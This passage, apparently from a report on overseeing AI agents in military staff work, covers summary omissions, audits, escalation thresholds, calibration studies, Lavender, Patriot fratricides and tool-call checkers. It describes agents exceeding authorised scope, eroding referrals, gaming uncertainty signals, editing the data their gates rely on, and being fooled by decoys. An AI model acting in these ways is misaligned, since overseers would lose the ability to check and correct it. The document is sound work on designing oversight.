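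Omissions can also cluster in one kind of information. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) tested open-source models on hospital discharge reports. The best result for covering the reasons for admission was 83%, while the worst for follow-up care was 29%. A summary with those gaps would usually include what had happened but often omit what somebody still had to do.

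*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles to check for one kind of distortion, claims broader than the source had made. An example is a finding about some patients restated as a finding about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in expert-written summaries of the same medical articles.

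An instruction to avoid inaccuracies made every model that received it overgeneralise more, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Overgeneralisation would matter a great deal in intelligence work, where "one source" and "probably" are often the most important words in a report.

The situation reports that aid agencies issue during disasters are the closest match to a headquarters product. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 professional reports with 261 that AI models drafted from social media posts about the same five disasters. One AI judge, using a checklist of 15 kinds of information, gave the best set of drafts about Cyclone Idai 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821. The other three AI judges scored the professionals higher, but the drafts clearly looked like finished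 reports.

Across three of the disasters, however, the drafts reproduced only 5.4–11.0% of the figures in official reports from the same day. Most of the missing figures had never appeared in the posts. Kumar checked 50 figures that software had marked as absent from the posts and confirmed that 45 were. A better model could not have recovered figures missing from the posts, because the choice of source had already excluded them.

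AI assistants that look up their own sources also have trouble with them. For the EBU and BBC report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the others had them in under 25%.

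None of these experiments used military material, and the trials that did are much less informative about omissions. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports informally that Microsoft's Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well, although some of its answers changed for no apparent reason. Small Wars Journal describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, which concluded that AI speeds up text-heavy parts of mission analysis but that people must validate the results.

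A commander cannot learn from such findings how often a summary of intelligence reports leaves out something important. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, intelligence staff from the US Air Force's 55th Wing treat it as an open question how anyone could confirm that AI summaries meet the intelligence community's standards, which include traceability to sources. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research in that field, found no paper that measured whether AI-assisted intelligence made decisions faster or more accurate.

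### Auditing the discarded reports

Even a good filter is hard to audit, as a hypothetical example shows. In one night, 10,000 reports arrive, of which 100 matter. The agent passes 150 to the staff, including 95 of the 100 that matter. The staff will discover the 55 false leads by reading them, but they will not see the 5 important reports among the 9,850 that the agent discarded.

An auditor would have to read about 4,400 of the 9,850 discarded reports, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five important ones. In a sample of *n* reports, the chance of missing any given important report is 1 − *n*/9,850, and the chance of missing all five is very nearly (1 − *n*/9,850)⁵. This falls to 0.05 when 1 − *n*/9,850 is about 0.549, which means sampling about 45.1% of the pile. The exact figure, if no report is drawn twice, is 4,439.

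| Discarded reports read | Chance of finding at least one of the five | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 500 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 41% | 0.5 |
| 4,439 | 95% | 2.3 |

Reading 4,439 reports at one minute each would take 74 hours, and the auditor would probably still miss some of the five. A 95% chance of finding all five would require reading about 9,750 reports, which would use up almost all the time the agent saves the staff.

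Finding no important reports in a small sample is weak reassurance. If the auditor reads 300 discarded reports and finds no important ones, the pile could still contain as many as 96 at the same level of confidence, which is about as many as the agent found.

Auditing over many nights helps. If auditors read 500 discarded reports a night and the agent keeps missing five a night, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss within twelve nights. They would learn something about the agent's habits, but too late to act on most of the reports it missed. The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way throughout, which is doubtful for a system with persistent memory.

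### Checking what nobody saw

Overseers need a way to check the reports that the agent discards. Having the agent refer doubtful reports to a person is not enough, because it may be confident when it discards an important one. An auditor can also review a random sample of the discarded reports. This is slow, but it does not require guessing which kinds of report the agent tends to miss. The auditor must be able to recognise an important report, which may be difficult when the report matters only in combination with others.

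A second filter can greatly reduce how much an auditor has to read. Lin and colleagues built one for medical summaries by training a model on past admissions to predict which sentences from the notes a clinician would include. For each new patient, the software takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks which ones the summary leaves out. This takes under 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary. Clinicians confirmed more than half of the flagged omissions they reviewed, so a filter that worked as well on military reports could let an auditor read dozens of sentences instead of thousands.

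The second filter is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two filters built on the same language model may both miss the lorries at the ford. Lin and colleagues' model was trained on what clinicians had written, so it probably misses some of the same things they did. A military version trained on old staff reports would be weakest on unprecedented events, which a commander would most regret missing. A modest random sample is still worth taking because it can reveal errors that both filters make.

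*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) proposes a more targeted check. It replaces one fact in the source with a similar one, keeps the summary unchanged and measures how much the summary's likelihood under a language model falls. If the likelihood barely changes, the summary may not have depended on that fact. The result is sensitive to wording, and someone has to choose the fact to test, so the method would suit a commander's listed questions better than searching for unexpected information.

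All of these checks miss a source that the agent never queried, because that source's reports are not in the discarded pile. To find such sources, auditors need a log that compares the agent's queries with the full list of sources it could have used. In the naval case, the log would show that the system had not consulted the acoustic sensors about a sector for six hours. It would not show whether the sensors had detected anything, but a watch officer could query them directly, and an auditor could send occasional random queries to neglected sources. An agent that makes thousands of queries a night will produce a log too long to read in full, so the list of unused sources is probably the most useful part.

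Labels that separate observation from inference address the problem at the change of watch. The control loop could attach them automatically. It would stamp sensor data with its source and time, and label anything the model writes as inference until a person confirms it. If the model assigned the labels, they would be inferences too. Sensor data may still contain some inference, since a radar's software may have classified a contact before the agent receives it. Even so, the relieving officer would see that "fishing vessel" was a guess based on six-hour-old data, and could send an aircraft to look.

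## Deciding what needs scrutiny

Suppose the agent has kept the report about the vehicles and shown it to the officer with a recommendation to treat them as a military column. The officer can open the radar track and photographs, or accept the recommendation without checking them. An officer can check every recommendation if there are ten a night, but would have to accept most of them unchecked if there were a thousand, so something has to determine which ones get checked.

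Escalation determines which items go to a person. The person then decides how closely to examine each one, and software can influence that decision too, for instance by showing a high score beside a name.

Referring an item to a human reviewer is also different from expressing doubt about it. An agent might correctly conclude that one blurred photograph cannot show whether the lorries in it are military. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in businesses, treats this kind of answer as a valid result of the task, and whether to send it to a reviewer as a separate decision.

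### Confidence, consequence and novelty

Under the simplest rule, the agent gives each recommendation a confidence score, and a person reviews anything below a threshold. The rule adds almost no overhead and directs staff time to low-confidence cases, but it lets through every error the agent makes with high confidence.

A rule based on consequence assigns scrutiny according to how much harm an error would do. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A rule that sorts by type of action would treat them alike because both are unit reassignments. A better rule has to account for the plan and the timing, but if the agent makes that assessment, it is again choosing what people check.

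One calculation can account for both confidence and consequence. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe a rule from research on "learning to defer", under which a system refers an item to a person when the expected loss from its own answer exceeds the expected loss from the person's answer plus the loss from asking. Suppose a mistaken fuel delivery causes a loss of 10 units and a mistaken strike causes a loss of 1,000. A delivery with a 10% chance of error has an expected loss of 1, and a strike with a 1% chance of error has an expected loss of 10. The strike deserves the check, although the agent is much more confident about it. Under the same rule, a referral gains nothing if the person would do no better, for example because they have the same blurred photograph. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) likewise distinguishes the answers that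 are probably wrong from the ones a limited staff should inspect.

The remaining reason to scrutinize an item is novelty. Software can compare each item with the system's training or test material and refer those that look unfamiliar to staff. This is sensible because a confidence score that was reliable on one set of cases may be unreliable on another. But at the start of a campaign nearly everything is unfamiliar, so staff would get more referrals than they could review. The software can also miss good decoys, which look like things the system has seen many times.

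### Calibration

A confidence score is *calibrated* if, among all the items that receive a confidence of *p*, a fraction *p* turn out to be correct:

Pr(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

If a calibrated agent gives 100 recommendations a confidence of 80%, about 80 of them will be right.

A calibrated score can still be useless for escalation. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an agent that gives every one of them 98% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to identify the 20. To be useful for escalation, wrong recommendations need to score lower than correct ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct recommendation has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

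The rule for referring decisions determines whether the ranking or the calibration of an agent's confidence scores matters more. A rule that refers the 100 least certain decisions uses only the order of the scores, while one that refers anything below 90% depends on their values, so an overconfident agent will refer too little. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a system whose scores worked well despite imperfect calibration. At a threshold of 0.5, the system handled 251 decisions (69%) without escalating them, and 250 of these were valid.

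Agents add a complication because they reach a recommendation in several steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues use a coin toss to show why confidence in each step is a poor guide to confidence in the whole. If two steps each succeed half the time, 50% confidence is calibrated for each. Multiplying gives 25% confidence that both succeed. But the true probability is 50% if both steps succeed only when the same toss lands heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. An agent's confidence could therefore be well calibrated when it identifies each vehicle in a column but badly calibrated when it infers what the column is doing.

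### A thousand recommendations

Escalation by confidence can fail without any sign of trouble. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and refers the 100 with the lowest confidence for review. On an ordinary night, those 100 include 15 of the errors, so the other 5 pass without review.

On another night there are again 20 errors, but 8 of them come from decoys that the agent misidentifies with high confidence, and it refers none of these. It refers 9 of the other 12, the same three-quarters share as before. The remaining 3 errors and the 8 from decoys pass without referral, for a total of 11.

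| | Ordinary night | Night with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 20 |
| Recommendations referred | 100 | 100 |
| Errors among the referrals | 15 | 9 |
| Errors that pass | 5 | 11 |

More than twice as many errors now pass, while the staff's workload is unchanged. Reviewers find 9 errors instead of 15, so a supervisor who counted the errors they found might conclude that the agent was improving. Raising the quota to 200 would probably not help much, because the decoys are at the confident end of the list.

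Both columns assume that reviewers recognise every error they receive. If they catch four in five, 8 errors pass on the ordinary night.

### How well agents know when they are wrong

The ordinary-night scenario may already be too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models 100 hard programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

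| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

An agent that is right 98% of the time can be overconfident by at most two points on average, so the large gap between predicted and actual success would not carry over to it. The AUROC column is more relevant. The agent in the example needs an AUROC of about 0.83 to get 15 of its 20 errors into the bottom 100, even if its scores are in random order within the referred and unreferred groups. At 0.6, assuming the scores follow bell curves, the bottom 100 would contain only three or four of the errors. These results are for programming rather than target identification, so a military agent's AUROC could be better or worse.

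Confidence during the task was no more useful. For two of the three models, it fell during most tasks, but by nearly the same amount whether the model went on to succeed or fail.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which short programming tasks they could do. In one experiment, models could accept or decline contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but went wrong because the estimates were too high. An escalation rule has the same weakness, since even a sensible threshold will let errors through if the confidence it uses is inflated. On longer tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models in the study became more overconfident as they worked.

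Newer models have the problem too. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38, and both gaps grew slightly on harder tasks. Lin, Lan and colleagues' own experiments used four models and up to 50 steps. Agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

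Training can make an agent's stated confidence a usable early warning of failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) did this without hurting performance by rewarding a small agent for stating confidence that matched its eventual results. The agent learned which tasks it would fail, but not which of its attempts at a given task would fail. A military equivalent might learn that night photographs are difficult without learning to tell when it has misread a particular one. The positive results come from two simulated text environments, and a third test, on web shopping, was inconclusive.

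A model's stated confidence can reduce the amount of human review needed, even if it is a mediocre guide to error. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) had a model classify cancer patients' courses of treatment, with clinicians reviewing some of its answers. To bring the remaining error down to 5%, clinicians had to review 81.9% of patients if they chose them at random, 62.2% if they started with those on which the model reported the lowest confidence, and 44.6% if they used a separate selection method that did not rely on the model's stated confidence. There is therefore a good case for using an agent's doubts to direct reviewers' attention, but its confidence is only a weak reason to skip review. None of these experiments included an adversary trying to induce confident mistakes.

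### Lavender

The best-known military dispute about scrutiny concerns Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. It was not an agent by either side's description. It scored or cross-referenced people, and nobody has claimed that it pursued a goal over several steps.

The Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published the press account in April 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the journalist relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand involvement. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their accounts, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The sources said officers knew that the system was only 90% accurate, yet spent seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. One source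 estimated about 20 seconds per name and described the staff as a "rubber stamp". Fortune could not verify the accounts.

The Israeli military denies much of this. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it says it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It describes the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack." It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary that compares the two accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

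The military and the sources contradict each other on what the software was, but their accounts of scrutiny may be compatible. The military describes what its directives required, while the sources describe what officers did, and officers under pressure can reduce a required independent examination to 20 seconds.

If the sources are right, both people and software shaped how closely targets were checked. The Washington Times quotes the journalist as saying that the army gave "sweeping approval" for officers to adopt the lists, with no requirement to examine the raw intelligence. People made that decision, but the length of the list made it attractive, because checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each. The reported check, confirming that a target was a man, was also poorly suited to catching the likely error. It would catch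 a woman listed by mistake, but not a man wrongly listed as a militant.

A headquarters needs to know not only whether a person reviewed each item, but also how long the review took, what evidence the reviewer opened and which mistakes the check could have detected.

### Army Cyber Command's task-by-task review

Army Cyber Command is widening its agents' freedom one task at a time, and a governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build and train the agents, does much of the preparation. According to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), each agent trains for a particular job to the same standard as a human, then goes on a mission with a person watching.

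The command's leaders meet every day to set the agents' guardrails. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Eubank as saying in August, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." He also said then that humans were "in and on the loop", which suggests that some agents were already acting while people watched. When he said in October that all work has a human in the loop, he may have been including work where humans are only on the loop.

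This arrangement has an important advantage over escalation by confidence. People outside the agent decide what it may do alone, so it cannot avoid a check by reporting high confidence. The weakness is that each permission covers a broad task. An agent that handles routine log entries well may get permission to process all entries alone, including the rare one that an intruder has disguised as routine.

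Daily human checks currently show how often an agent is wrong, and that evidence can justify letting it work unsupervised. If the board gives permission and the checks stop, the command will have no comparable record of whether the agent is still doing well. In his published remarks, Eubank did not specify what error rate an agent must reach or what would make the board withdraw permission.

Speed adds to the difficulty. Ceder reports Eubank's claim that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Nobody can check that much work by repeating it, so even tasks that stay under human review need a rule for which parts the reviewer examines. The choice of model matters too. Eubank told DefenseScoop that the command had purposely avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of cost. If it uses much smaller models instead, the results in *Blind Spots*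 are a reason to be especially cautious about their confidence scores.

Meanwhile, the Army is seeking software that can act more independently. Project Griffin would produce a central system for automating the defence of Army networks, and MeriTalk reports that the project's initial awards will focus on autonomous responses within limits set by a human operator. According to DefenseScoop, the solicitation requires the system to distinguish real threats from false positives and keep a complete audit trail of its actions. A person might never see an alert that the system classed as a false positive, so the audit trail would need to include those classifications as well as the responses.

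### Who sets the threshold

A threshold trades errors against staff time, so whoever sets it holds what Alberts and Hayes call a decision right. Lowering it from 90% to 70% can instantly empty a long queue. An engineer may be the only person who knows how to make the change, but the commander should approve it because the commander is responsible for the errors that then get through.

Setting a threshold well takes data. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a system that passed one model's doubtful judgments to GPT-6. With a threshold chosen from 96 labelled examples, the system passed on a median of 32% of judgments and the risk of error was 5.2%. With 384 examples, these figures fell to 13% and 2.9%. A headquarters may struggle to collect even a few hundred examples, because labelling one means establishing what was really at the crossing, and sometimes this is never established.

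A watch officer may need to change the threshold during a crisis. A reasonable arrangement would allow this within limits, record the change and cancel it at the end of the watch. The agent should not be able to change the threshold itself, because an agent that adjusts its priorities as circumstances change could begin to treat referrals as delays and make fewer of them, and the staff might welcome the lighter load.

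The agent's own judgment could help decide what needs review if the agent can add items to the review list but cannot remove any that other rules have put there. The cancer study suggests that excluding the agent's judgment would waste reviewers' time. But the decoys show the danger of relying on it, since the same misreading produces both the wrong answer and the high confidence that keeps it from review. Even with this safeguard, training an agent to report doubt needs care. Lin, Lan and colleagues warn that rewarding uncertainty signals may give an agent an incentive to manipulate them without fixing the underlying errors.

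### Mandatory checks, random checks and separate reviewers

A fixed mandatory check sends every item in a category to a person. On the night with decoys, a rule covering every strike recommendation would send a person any decoy the agent proposed to attack, however confident the agent was. The reviewer might still be fooled, but would have a chance to notice. Lin, Lan and colleagues similarly argue for restricting whole classes of irreversible action, because a coarse but reliable rule may limit the worst harm when confidence scores are wrong. Mandatory checks work badly when a category is too large to review carefully, as 20-second reviews suggest, and they miss harmful items outside the category. An enemy who knows the categories can also exploit the gaps.

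Random checks are much harder to evade, but they find few errors. If reviewers examined 20 of the 900 recommendations not referred to them each night, they would find about seven errors in thirty nights with decoys and about three in thirty nights without them. As with audits of discarded reports, this is too slow to catch most of the bad recommendations. But unlike the other two methods, it provides an estimate of the error rate that does not depend on the agent's confidence. Army Cyber Command could also use the same sampling to keep measuring an agent after allowing it to work alone.

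A separate reviewer can examine far more items if it is another AI model, but its ratings depend a good deal on its instructions. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the solution was correct, the share of failed solutions that it rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. The cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instructions lowered confidence almost equally for good and bad solutions, so they did not help distinguish them. The other two models showed some improvement in telling good solutions from bad, but the sample was too small to be sure.

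Using several different models gives less protection than it might seem to. In 87% of cases, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed before any work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent estimated how often a repeat of an analysis would give a more positive answer, and its estimates were only weakly related to the results of actual repeats.

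An AI reviewer can also be too easily persuaded by the work it reviews. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the rate of false positives from AI judges by up to 90%. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' cases, an agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, while another agent that saw the plausible but faulty solution estimated 82%.

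A reviewer, human or AI, should therefore look at the photographs and the radar track before seeing the agent's conclusion or its score. In human reviewers, this also guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Reviewing this way takes longer than approving a recommendation, so a headquarters would probably have time to do it only for the mandatory categories and the random sample.

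## Deciding when a process may proceed

A careful review does little good if the process doesn't wait for it. While the officer compares the photographs with the radar track, the agent could move a drone to the crossing, ask an artillery unit about its ammunition and draft the order for a strike. Whether it may do so depends on gates, which are points that a process may pass only when a stated condition holds or a named person consents.

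A gate has a condition that must be true before the next step begins, a holder (the person or program that decides whether it is true), and a default that applies if the holder does nothing. Staffs usually write down the condition and the holder but forget the default. For example, the rule "The watch officer reviews all changes to drone tasking" names a holder but does not specify where the drone goes while the watch officer is unavailable.

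### Levels of consent

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) sets out a ten-level scale of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The scale runs from a person doing all the work to the computer acting and deciding whether to tell anyone. Four levels from the middle cover most of the gates in a headquarters.

| Level of consent | What the officer must do for the drone to move | If the officer does nothing |
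|---|---|---|
| The system suggests and waits | Order the move | The drone stays |
| The system acts on approval | Approve the move | The drone stays |
| The system acts unless vetoed in time | Nothing | The drone moves when the time runs out |
| The system acts and reports | Nothing | The drone has already moved |

A system that needs approval to act and one that acts unless vetoed can show an officer the same request and the same two buttons. Suppose an agent makes 40 requests to move drones in a night, and the officer approves 27, refuses 3 and does not get to the other 10. Then 27 moves go ahead if the system needs approval, and 37 if it acts unless vetoed. The extra 10 go ahead without a human decision. At the officer's usual rate of refusal, the officer would have refused about one of them.

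The length of the veto window matters nearly as much. If an officer takes two minutes on average to answer and is equally likely to answer at any moment, the chance of no answer within *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/2). The officer fails to answer in time 61% of the time with a one-minute window and 8% of the time with a five-minute window. Shortening the window from five minutes to one therefore moves about half of the decisions from the officer to the machine, without changing anyone's formal authority.

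Waiting is not always the safer default. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is right. When nobody answers, going ahead has the lower expected loss if

(1 − *p*) × loss from a wrong action < *p* × loss from wrongly waiting.

Suppose a strike has a probability *p* = 0.95 of being correct, a mistaken strike means a loss of 1,000 units, and a missed opportunity means a loss of 20. The expected loss is 50 from striking and 19 from waiting, so the system should wait. For an incoming missile, wrongly waiting might also mean a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from waiting is then 950, so the system should fire. This is the basic argument for automatic air defence, but it depends heavily on *p*, which people can easily overestimate when the software is good.

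### The Patriot losses of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system can use either default. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had warned about the automatic mode since the early 1990s, and his paper is an expert's personal account, not an official finding.

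During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, queried the jet's electronic identification system, got no reply and fired.

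A human crew made the decision to fire and followed its rules of engagement. But the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and that classification determined how long the crew had to decide. The British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. It also found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

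The software was one of several causes. The board concluded that the Tornado's identification system had a fault the aircrew did not know about. The battery also lacked one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, which left the battery's crew with a poor picture of the airspace.

The second loss was a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, and accounts differ on what people decided. According to US Central Command's findings, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the air defence headquarters, which made the same mistake. A second battery then did so too. Each report made the other units more confident, and the headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles.

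According to Hawley, units had put their launchers on standby after the Tornado loss so that commanders would get a second look before an engagement. When a false missile track appeared, the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired although nobody had ordered it to.

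If Hawley is right, the standby order added an approval step before an existing one that still defaulted to firing. The officer who gave the first approval therefore gave both, believing that another decision was still to come. Central Command's account is the official one, but its public summary does not explain how operators mistook a plane for a faster missile. The two accounts conflict on whether operators wrongly decided to fire, as Central Command holds, or the system fired by default.

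The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and judged it a poor match for the war. The protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were 9 engagements of ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. Even if the software had recognised every missile and mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine correct identifications, so *p* would have been about 69%.

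The board recommended more operator oversight and control. But it called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths.

Hawley reports that immediately after the second loss, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to authorise each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in his view the change effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the new requirement was never tested by a case in which a controller answered too late.

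### Administrative steps with large effects

Most steps in a headquarters look much less dangerous than launching a missile. In Richard and colleagues' hypothetical case, the same tool could move a maintenance unit and remove the unit that screens the main attack. A gate based on the type of action has to hold both reassignments for an officer's approval or let both proceed. If it holds both, the officer gets too many routine requests to review, but if it lets both proceed, the attack could be left exposed.

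Staff cannot solve this by labelling every move in advance. Richard and colleagues point out that the units and data feeds are on record, but the reallocations an agent might build from them are not. They also argue that the agent has whatever authority its tools give it, so if a tool can move any unit, the agent can too, regardless of what a commander has explicitly authorised.

A better condition would refer to the plan, for example by holding any move of a unit that has a task in the next six hours. This would hold the screening unit's move and allow the maintenance unit's, even though nobody had foreseen either proposal. The condition depends on the plan being up to date, and it would miss a unit whose importance nobody had recorded, such as a maintenance team that is about to repair the force's only bridging vehicle.

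Deciding whether a change of priorities may proceed is harder. In another of Richard and colleagues' cases, an agent that coordinates several levels of command reorders their priorities as the situation develops. A reordering based on new intelligence looks the same from outside as one based on a misreading of the commander's intent.

At the river, the agent might move the drones from the southern crossing to the northern one because a patrol has just reported bridging equipment there. It might also move them because the commander wrote "prevent a crossing in strength" and the agent interpreted this as meaning only vehicles, so it disregarded infantry with boats in the south. The order to the drones would be the same in both cases. Subordinate headquarters would then change their tasks to fit the new priorities, so if the agent had misinterpreted the commander, the mistake would spread and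 become harder to reverse.

An officer who sees only the new order cannot tell whether the agent is responding to new information or has misread the commander's intent. The gate should therefore also require the report that prompted the change and the part of the intent it serves, and hold any change that comes without new information. This would catch some misreadings. An agent could still cite a genuine report to support a mistaken aim, so the officer has to judge whether the report justifies the change given what the commander meant. The gate also belongs at the highest level affected, before the lower headquarters act. This will delay some justified changes, which is a real drawback in a system meant to adapt quickly.

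### Tasking a second sensor

The vendor Scale AI proposes "agentic alerting", in which a second sensor starts to investigate as soon as the first raises an alert. Tadross and Jonker present this as part of moving commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop", because they consider manual review of every piece of data a "fatal bottleneck". Their argument is good for this step, because it uses no force. A second look can also prevent a terrible mistake, and more information might well have saved the Tornado.

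The process has still advanced. The second sensor has stopped watching whatever it was watching, and if it is a radar, its transmissions may reveal its position. Its result could also satisfy the condition for the next gate, such as a rule that staff may nominate a target once two sensors have detected it. An agent that selects the second sensor and interprets its result could then open that gate without anyone's consent.

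Two detections are also weaker evidence than they seem if they share a source of error. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18 loss, the second battery's mistake made operators more confident in the first. An analyst should therefore check that two detections are independent before they count towards a target nomination. A sensible compromise would let the agent task idle sensors that do not transmit, but require a person's consent before it takes a sensor off another job.

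### How a rule blocks a tool call

A model may fail to follow instructions, so telling an agent "do not move the screening unit" does not create a gate. In 2026, agents built on the most advanced models exceeded the scope their developers had authorised.

Engineers can put a more reliable barrier between the model and its tools, at the point where the control loop turns the model's output into a tool call. A check there could work as follows:

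1. The model requests a reassignment of the screening unit, with a destination and a time.
2. The control loop passes the request to a checker, a separate program that the model cannot alter.
3. The checker applies the rule for that tool, which requires the operations officer's approval if the unit has a task in the next six hours. The plan lists a screening task at 05:00, so the rule applies.
4. The checker searches for a current approval that matches the unit, the destination and the time, and finds none.
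5. It blocks the call, logs it and sends a request to the operations officer. The tool never receives the call, so the unit stays where it is.
6. If the officer approves, the checker releases that move and no other.

The rule applies regardless of the model's reasons, so a persuasive explanation does not get the call approved. Richard and colleagues describe designs in which engineers formally verify the policy before deployment, so each call needs only a quick comparison. They also describe a looser guarantee, that an agent will comply with a rule with at least a stated probability. At 99.9%, an agent that makes 10,000 calls could break the rule about ten times. That may be tolerable for database queries but not for the screening unit. Researchers have so far tested runtime rules under a narrow range of operating conditions.

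Such rules cannot fully capture a mission goal like "protect the flank of the main attack". The six-hour rule prevents only one way of failing. The agent could still leave the unit in place and divert its fuel, or take away the drone it relies on for warning. Engineers could write a rule against each of these, but they would never know whether the list was complete. Each new rule might also block a useful action. For example, if the enemy appears on the other flank, moving the unit may be the best way to protect the attack.

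A checker can compare a unit's name or a time with a stored value, but it has no such value for whether a move protects the flank, which depends on the enemy's intentions, the ground and how much risk the commander will accept. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend runtime rules for the outer limits of an agent's behaviour, where engineers can state exactly what they want to prevent.

Even exact rules can have loopholes. Several small moves that the rules permit could together leave the flank unprotected. An agent that can edit the plan might delete the screening task and then move the unit without breaking the rule, so it should not have permission to change the data that its own gates depend on. The agent might also send the unit's headquarters a message recommending the move, which a tired duty officer could mistake for an order. Some messages therefore need a gate as much as the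 reassignment tool does.

### When the named person does not answer

A gate needs a named person when the step is hard to reverse, commits forces or changes what later gates depend on. Fixed rules can handle much of the rest. For the river crossing, a headquarters might divide the gates like this:

| Step | Holder | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Query an approved database | Fixed rule | The query runs |
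| Task an idle sensor that does not transmit | Fixed rule | The sensor looks, and the agent reports it |
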